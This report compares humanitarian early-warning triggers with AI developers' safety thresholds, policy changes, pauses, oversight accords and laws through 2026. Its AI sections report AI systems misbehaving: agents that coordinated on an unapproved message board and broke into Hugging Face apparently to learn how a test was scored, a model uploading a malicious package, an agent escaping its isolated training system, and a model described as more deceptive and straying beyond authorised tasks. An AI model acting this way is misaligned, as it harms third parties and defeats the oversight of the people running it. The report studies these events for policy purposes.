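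Little is known about whether it costs more to deliver cash early. The 2021 study of the Jamuna flood suggests that planning and running an operation before a disaster can be cheaper. The International Rescue Committee's figures from Nigeria suggest that early cash, like other cash aid, costs less per household in larger and longer programmes. Neither source establishes how the costs of early and late delivery compare once watching forecasts and keeping staff ready in quiet years are included. Humphrey and Kurtz call for more and better cost analysis. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* reports that two 2025 reviews, by WFP and Start Network, found measurable benefits but also a need for more rigorous evaluation.

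Early aid could also do harm if people who expect it stop protecting themselves, which economists call charity hazard. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) tested for this among the Mongolian herders by matching the trial's 421 chosen households and 504 others to records of who bought livestock insurance for the following winter. Early cash had almost no overall effect on how many herders bought insurance, and those who had bought it before became more likely to buy it again.

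The result is reassuring but not conclusive. The data are compatible with a fall in insurance uptake of up to 2 percentage points, which would be noticeable because only 7–20% of herders in the provinces studied bought the insurance in a typical year. The study also covered only a single payment, so it can't show whether herders who received early cash every few winters would come to rely on it.

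## What happened when AI triggers were reached?

The evidence on AI triggers comes from a few occasions when a developer met a threshold, or couldn't tell whether it had, and had to decide what to do. Nobody has tested these triggers in trials like those of early cash payments in Nepal and Bangladesh. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has acted on one threshold it wasn't sure it had met and declared another met based on a forecast.

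### The weapons safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's models began to pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The long laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the matter, partly because newer, more capable models came out while it was under way. If a slow trial finds that an old model gives dangerous help, newer and more capable models very probably do too, but a finding that the old model was harmless can hardly ever show that the latest one is safe.

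Anthropic still had no answer when it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy called for. This is the closest AI case to the Jamuna plan, because the company carried out the response it had written down. The cost-loss rule also supports the decision. Anthropic says it could adopt the safeguards at reasonable cost, so even a fairly low probability of a catastrophic attack would have justified them. The company also credits the policy with getting the work done, since staff had to build better classifiers before they could launch a model.

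The uncertainty did more damage outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act as well. It concedes that a company can't make a strong case to others when it is unsure whether its own model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's competitors had also never accepted its threshold, whereas the agencies on the Jamuna had all accepted the same one in June and so didn't need to persuade each other in July.

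A fault in the response came to light more than a year later. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of the weapons risk, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had acted on its trigger, but part of the protection was missing. Aid can also fail to arrive, as it did for the Bangladeshi families WFP couldn't reach by phone in 2020. A family knows when its cash hasn't come, but nobody complains when a filter fails to block a question, so developers have to look for this kind of failure themselves.

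### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's other threshold concerns AI that does AI research. If models greatly speed up the building of better models, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner, leaving less time to test for it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold can be reached in either of two ways.

The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with both the pace the company would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely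 to lead to even faster progress.

A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. Because these gains multiply, two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer would have to achieve in one year to double the rate.

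Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve this. In the same example, if computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. All these figures are rough, but they explain why the company regards a doubling of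 progress as dramatic.

Anthropic has reworded the second route more than once, most recently on 8 July 2026, to address cases where AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI because good ideas are harder to find, but AI keeps it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not met because a steady pace is not a sign of a coming acceleration.

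That reasoning is coherent, and the company admits that the threshold has proved hard to define. But it made the change a week before 15 July, the date at the centre of a dispute over whether its models had already crossed the threshold. Agencies on the Jamuna also revised their thresholds, but they did so before the flood season and could check the new ones against decades of river levels. There is no such record for the AI threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the change clarified the definition or made it more convenient.

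### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic reported that it was below the threshold, then declared within three months that it had met it. The dates come from Zinner, Cotra, ai.rud.is and METR's reviews.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In a stock-market filing, it warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
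| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it may "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes two reports on the acceleration |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | In a second amendment to the filing, it declares the threshold met |

The August figure came from a redacted public report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

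METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Both phrases are accurate, but because the threshold is 2, "less than 2" suggests that the company is safely below it, while "roughly 2" suggests that it may already be there.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report had kept its rating of the risk at "low", but with less conviction than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

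METR also made its own estimate, using an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmark scores. It found that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before (Radar Digital, *Anthropic*, 2026), with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That range is too wide for the differences between 1.9, 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

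The Jamuna planners dealt with a similar problem by lowering their trigger by the forecast's typical error. The bottom of METR's range is about 0.6 below its estimate. If Anthropic had lowered its threshold by 0.6, to 1.4, the figure in its August report would have been well above the threshold.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR also thought the pace might have picked up for several reasons at first, but that automation was probably the main reason it had continued. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's finding calls for some caution because it applies to well-specified tasks, which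 models may be learning faster than the messier parts of research.

Readers can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the material could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, since an account of how AI speeds up research partly explains how to do it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where redactions affected them. Brinsa objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence. Having an outside reviewer with private access is much better than having none, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

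### A trigger based on a forecast

On 10 November Anthropic said it had decided that it met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the second route requires the company only to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic acted on a forecast, as aid agencies do when they release money before a flood.

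Forecasts are used because most measurements of AI progress lag behind the progress itself. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, researchers have already done the work behind it. For example, if a hypothetical developer finished a new model every three months and needed three models on the faster trend to rule out luck, it would take nine months to confirm that its pace had doubled. By then, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in eighteen months. Any safeguard that depended on that confirmation would start late.

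A forecast can give earlier warning, but people can check it afterwards only if it is specific. The readiness forecast on the Jamuna specified a place, a flow, a probability and a date, so Hassan could compare it with what happened on the river. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR also could not publish the company's forecasts for future models. If progress slows next year, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the November declaration was a false alarm.

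Anthropic's reasons for making the declaration in a filing are also open to interpretation. A company selling shares has to warn investors about risks, which encourages it to disclose a threshold early. But investors may also like to hear that its research is speeding up. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### The planned response and the pause

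Anthropic's policy lists what the company will do when it meets the research threshold. It will complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It will also get better at finding ways around its own safeguards and publish its progress subject to outside review, but the list does not include pausing.

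Anthropic's published goals had included similar projects since February, so some preparation could start before the declaration, much as aid agencies prepare after a readiness trigger. But on 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. In Bangladesh, CERF released its money within four hours because the agencies had worked out the implications beforehand.

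Part of the policy is also hard to apply when the company meets a threshold by forecast. Its rules on outside review and on delaying development refer to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But the second route measures the pace of progress across several models, and Anthropic had just judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The company could therefore have met the threshold without having a model covered by those rules.

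Even with such a model, the policy requires a delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that their models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case for its own. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

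On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a slowdown. Reports differ on what the company delayed. Eadicicco described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wrote that pretraining, the first main stage of training, had moved from November to January. Gangwar also reported a new rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

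Amodei said no specific incident or concern had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. By his account, the policy permitted the delay but did not require it. The Mozambique Red Cross similarly chose to act before Storm Chalane, although the forecast was below its trigger. In both cases discretion added protection, but when no trigger has been reached, a company can also decide not to slow down.

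The three measures address different risks. The research threshold concerns what models do inside the company, so pausing public releases does little about that risk by itself. Delaying training does more. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-week delay holds back up to twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, though much of the research can continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait fits the danger best, because it gives staff a fixed period to examine a model before it helps build the next one. It is also the only one of the three that works like the lead time in an aid plan. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how long the necessary checks take.

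Anthropic's delay has a review date but no published test for ending it. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A stop mechanism in an aid plan would specify how much progress was enough. Without such a test, outsiders might not be able to tell whether Anthropic restarted because it had fixed its security or because a competitor had caught up.

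Anthropic's six-week delay was short, but it went further than critics had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's first filing as a sign that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the delay came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Amodei argues that a complete stop, which some people want, is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology has great benefits, but that developers need to slow down enough to build it safely.

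Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after they began trading. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will punish any company that slows down. Anthropic also has some legal room to slow down. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

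Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

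A poor result stopped a release, which is how a trigger should work. But the capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework measure what a model can do, and this model failed because of how it behaved. Those thresholds can give a developer other reasons to hold a model back, but they would not have revealed this fault.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

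Anthropic had a similar problem. Gangwar reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where programmers download Python software.

A trigger tied to a model's release can't prevent harm done during testing, because testing comes before release. The developer runs the test to find out whether stronger safeguards are needed, and the test itself does the damage. Flood forecasters don't have this problem, because reading the river gauge at Bahadurabad doesn't cause flooding. The problem also gets worse as tests get better. When testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, the model may be under the fewest restraints while they still know least about what it can do.

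OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Both views have some merit. Developers test models to discover dangerous behaviour before the public can use them, and this test revealed some. But developers test hacking skill because a model may be good at hacking, so they have reason to secure the test against that possibility.

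OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, but by then its agents had already attacked another company. A trigger for this kind of harm would have to come before the test. Results from an earlier or smaller model could serve as the warning, and the response would be to check that the test computers are isolated before the stronger model runs on them.

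## Who should measure, decide and pay?

In the AI cases so far, the company that would lose time or income by responding also ran the tests and decided what they meant. A trigger binds such a company only if the company can't quietly weaken it by raising the threshold, choosing an easier test, treating an unclear result as reassuring, or never setting aside the staff for the response. Changing a trigger openly before anyone knows whether it will be met, as the Jamuna agencies did before the 2020 flood season, is different.

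### How aid agencies divide the work

The Jamuna forecasts came from GloFAS, which the European Union runs, and from the Bangladeshi government's flood centre. Neither the EU nor the flood centre had to pay if a forecast passed the trigger level. CERF had to pay, but it had already committed the money, so it couldn't save anything by doubting the forecast in July.

The roles weren't completely separate, because the Red Crescent led the team that confirmed the forecasts and was also due to receive part of the money. If that gave it any bias, it was towards declaring a trigger too readily, which would lead to false alarms that waste some cash and supplies. An AI developer that tests its own model has the opposite bias, because a positive result would delay it and reduce its sales. That bias would lead to missed dangers.

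The plan also gave the Red Crescent little room to act on a bias, because anyone with the flood centre's forecast could check whether it met the trigger. Outsiders can't do the same for a threshold worded as "significant help".

### Automatic release and expert discretion

Aid agencies disagree about how far experts should be able to override a trigger. Releasing money automatically is fast and protects officials from blame, but it repeats any mistake in the rule. Experts can correct a mistake, as the Mozambique Red Cross tried to do before Storm Chalane, but they can also delay or refuse payment, as the donors behind the pandemic facility's cash window could.

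The value of expert judgement depends heavily on whether experts can only add responses or can also cancel them. In an invented example, a trigger catches 70 of 100 disasters. Experts who can start a response without the trigger catch half of the other 30, which raises the total to 85. If they can also cancel responses, and wrongly cancel one in five of the 70, the total falls to 71, only one more than the trigger catches alone.

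Letting experts cancel a triggered payout would also prevent some false alarms, so a fund with little money might accept the tradeoff. The tradeoff is worse when the people who can cancel would also bear the losses from acting. OpenAI's leaders are in that position because they can reject their safety group's recommendation. Anthropic's voluntary delay in November 2026 was a safer use of discretion because it added a precaution rather than cancelling one.

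### When a government rejects a famine finding

Famine classification shows what an independent verdict can achieve when a powerful party dislikes it. UN agencies, governments and aid organisations use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to grade hunger from phase 1 to phase 5. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. A national working group, often led by the government, usually does the analysis. If it finds famine, or its members can't agree, outside specialists on the Famine Review Committee examine the evidence.

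In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. The government denied it. In December, Reuters reported that Sudan's agriculture minister had suspended the country's participation in the IPC, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty. The committee still published its next finding, that famine had reached five areas and would probably reach five more by May 2025.

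The government could reject the verdict but couldn't stop its publication. The verdict didn't release any money automatically, so donors could accept it and still not pay. A government can also make the next verdict harder to reach by refusing visas or blocking surveys, because committee members can only judge the data they receive. METR was in a similar position at Anthropic, which controlled the evidence.

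### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to prevent government-backed theft of model weights.

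The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective-action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer, so one company can make its own models safer without making the world safer. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

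A second reason, according to GovAI, was that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is an admission that a company can't be relied on to test itself when a positive result is expensive. Reducing the cost of a positive result makes honest testing easier, but it also weakens the response. Having someone else run the test would remove the incentive without weakening the response.

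Critics objected that people had understood the promise as unconditional, and some had relied on it when deciding where to work. Readers in 2023 had good reason to think the promise was close to unconditional. Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause that was in the policy from the start, but the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer that was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI says Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

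Another objection is that a rule does not bind a company that can revise it just before it would apply. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is an example. The old policy had two levels. At the lower level, when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The February version kept only the higher level and dropped that requirement. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared the remaining threshold met. Under the old policy, it might well have had to make its case before then.

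GovAI replies that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Another reply is that nobody should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to be right. Both are good reasons to change a rule, but not to let the company change it alone. A Red Cross society, by contrast, has to get its protocol approved by a committee that includes other societies.

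Dropping the promise also removed a signal, because a pause would have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed them to act. GovAI doubts that a published report would have the same effect, even if it concluded that the risk was unacceptable. It also argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive did so later that year.

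### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise to adopt a safeguard if rivals do the same. In its February policy, Anthropic said it would try to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it could be confident that other relevant developers were following them too. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there was strong evidence that it worked better at a comparable cost.

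The old policy was also conditional, but its default was different. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the strong safeguards would stay in place under the old policy but would never start under the new one.

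Whether a company should wait for its rivals before pausing depends on how much harm it would do by pausing alone. The table gives the yearly risk of a catastrophe in an invented example with two developers, one careful and one less careful.

| | Less careful developer carries on | Less careful developer pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer carries on** | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| **Careful developer pauses** | 2.1% | 0.4% |

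Pausing adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk if the rival carries on and removes 0.6 points if the rival pauses too. If we ignore lost income, the careful developer should pause when the chance that its rival will also pause is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. If pausing alone raised the risk to 3% instead of 2.1%, the required chance would be about 63%. Anthropic's demand for confidence about its competitors therefore makes sense only if a pause by one company alone would do considerable harm, and Anthropic has published no estimate of that harm. The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's pause doesn't affect the rival's decision. If it makes the rival more likely to pause, the case for going first is stronger.

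Some evidence suggests that competitors do slow down. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the isolated system it was being trained in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its own delay in November. A conditional promise might have turned these separate pauses into a joint one, but only if each company could check what the other was doing.

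### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, and Anthropic committed to having them whatever its competitors did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by late November.

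Evaluators inside a company can see models before release, which would help with harm that happens during testing, like the harm OpenAI's agents did. They could also tell competitors whether the company had really paused. But even with full access, they can't order the company to stop. And if the company chose them and can end the arrangement, they risk losing their role by criticizing the company.

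Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. The company has argued that there are no well-established organisations to do more extensive reviews. GovAI replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. Bringing in embedded evaluators is a step towards this.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

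- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

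The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The four layers also don't set a capability level that would trigger a response. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if its threshold is far too high, just as an auditor in Malawi could have confirmed that the drought model was running correctly even though it assumed the wrong type of maize.

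### Two proposals for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. A shared threshold would address the collective-action problem, because a company that stopped would know that its competitors had to stop at the same point.

Amodei wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) explains that a government agency, or a body it licenses, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would be based inside AI companies, as bank examiners are based inside the banks they supervise.

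In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies could use for capabilities research. He now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits are meant to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. They could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

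| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Perplexity; the first limit depends on whether people can still monitor models |
| **Who checks** | A government agency or licensed body | Not specified |
| **Penalty for passing a limit without safeguards** | The government can block training or release | Not specified |
| **Wait before a new model helps improve the next** | 60 to 90 days | None |

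Parekh notes that the waiting period in Amodei's proposal is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself. The gap illustrates the collective-action argument, since Anthropic is willing to accept a longer delay if its competitors have to accept it too.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a common measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

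Perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction.

Perplexity is a number, so it would leave less room for argument than "significant help". To compare companies fairly, someone would have to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of training. The bigger problem is basis risk, because further training or better tools can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. Perplexity might not reflect that change, and neither might a compute threshold. Perplexity might still work as a readiness trigger for closer evaluation. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, because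 its first limit depends on whether people can monitor the model, but deciding that again requires judgement. OpenAI's earlier *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

OpenAI has not proposed a level for the first limit, someone to check compliance or a penalty for exceeding the limit, so its proposal is closer to an agreement to negotiate than to a trigger. Amodei's proposal includes an enforcer, but Congress would have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Neither proposal alone would bind developers in China, although Amodei also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety.

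In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first essay, arguing that the industry should not regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company winning the race. Leading companies could indeed favour rules that are hardest on those trying to catch up. The November proposal partly addresses this by giving the decisions to a public agency. Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The objection is still a good reason for legislators to get technical advice from people who don't work for the companies.

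### What the laws require

The laws that existed in late 2026 mostly require developers to choose their own thresholds and publish them.

| | What developers must do | Check or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Publish a framework that describes their thresholds; report serious incidents within 15 days | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation |
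| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | Publish a framework | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| **European Union, AI Act** | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; the code of practice adds measurable risk tiers | The European Commission can test models, restrict sales and impose fines |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

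*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law, which New York and Illinois have used as a model. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies the power to check what they say. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws without committing the state to rules that may not work.

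California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can still change the framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days. A company can therefore move its threshold even when a model is about to reach it, as long as it discloses the change.

Companies can also keep their strictest promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company wrote a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI has separate documents too. A state that wanted to enforce a promise in the voluntary policy might find it missing from the legal framework.

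The European Commission has the strongest position of the four authorities because it can examine a model itself and keep it off the market, but companies that sign the code of practice still define their own risk tiers. The Commission is like a humanitarian fund that can refuse a badly designed plan, while California is more like one that can only penalise an agency for departing from its plan.

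### Paying for the response in advance

An AI developer usually has the money to respond to a warning, but when a model reaches a threshold, the engineers and computing power that could make it safer may be in use on the next one. Pre-arranged finance for AI would therefore mean reserving staff and computing power solely for responding to warnings. GovAI suggests a modest version, in which Anthropic would commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals.

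In July 2023 OpenAI made a similar commitment, promising to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had made the promise and also decided who could use the computers. CERF's money for the Jamuna was safer because the agencies had agreed the amounts in writing, and CERF had no competing use for the money once the trigger was met.

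A reserve would be more reliable if the developer didn't control it. For example, the developer could pay in advance for computing time that only outside evaluators could release, or put money into an account that pays for security work when a threshold is near. Either would cost little compared with training a leading model. But a developer can't easily keep skilled engineers in reserve, so it would need to name the people who would move to safety work and practise the move beforehand.

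Insurance could pay for some of the response. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure, which pays when an AI system performs worse than its supplier promised. As with drought insurance, the payout depends on a measurement, but aiSure covers ordinary business losses rather than the cost of holding back a dangerous model. Liability insurance is like aid sent after a disaster, because it pays people after they have been harmed.

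Developers could also pool the cost of pausing. Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance a year of needing a pause that costs it $2 billion. Each could pay $400 million a year into a fund that compensates whoever has to stop. If their pauses were independent, two or more companies would need to pause in about one year in four, and a fund holding $2 billion would run short. But competing models often reach similar abilities within months of each other, so several companies would tend to claim at once, as happens with aid funds in a strong El Niño.

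Money also can't restore a company's lead, which may be what it most fears losing. A fund that paid companies for pausing would create a new bias, because a developer with a disappointing model could declare it dangerous and collect $2 billion. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to run the test.

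## Which humanitarian methods can AI triggers use?

AI developers can copy how aid agencies organise a response more easily than how they choose the trigger level. A developer can name staff, reserve money and write a stop rule in advance. But flood planners have a long historical record, their actions and measurements don't affect the river, and they learn by the end of the season whether they were right. AI developers have none of these advantages in full.

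### No record of AI catastrophes

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so developers can't test a trigger against past ones as flood planners do, and a single catastrophe would show little about how often a trigger errs. However, a trigger based on a capability needs a record of how well people predict capabilities, and new models allow those predictions to be checked every few months. Two groups of forecasters have already made checkable predictions about AI and biology, and they erred in opposite directions.

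In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

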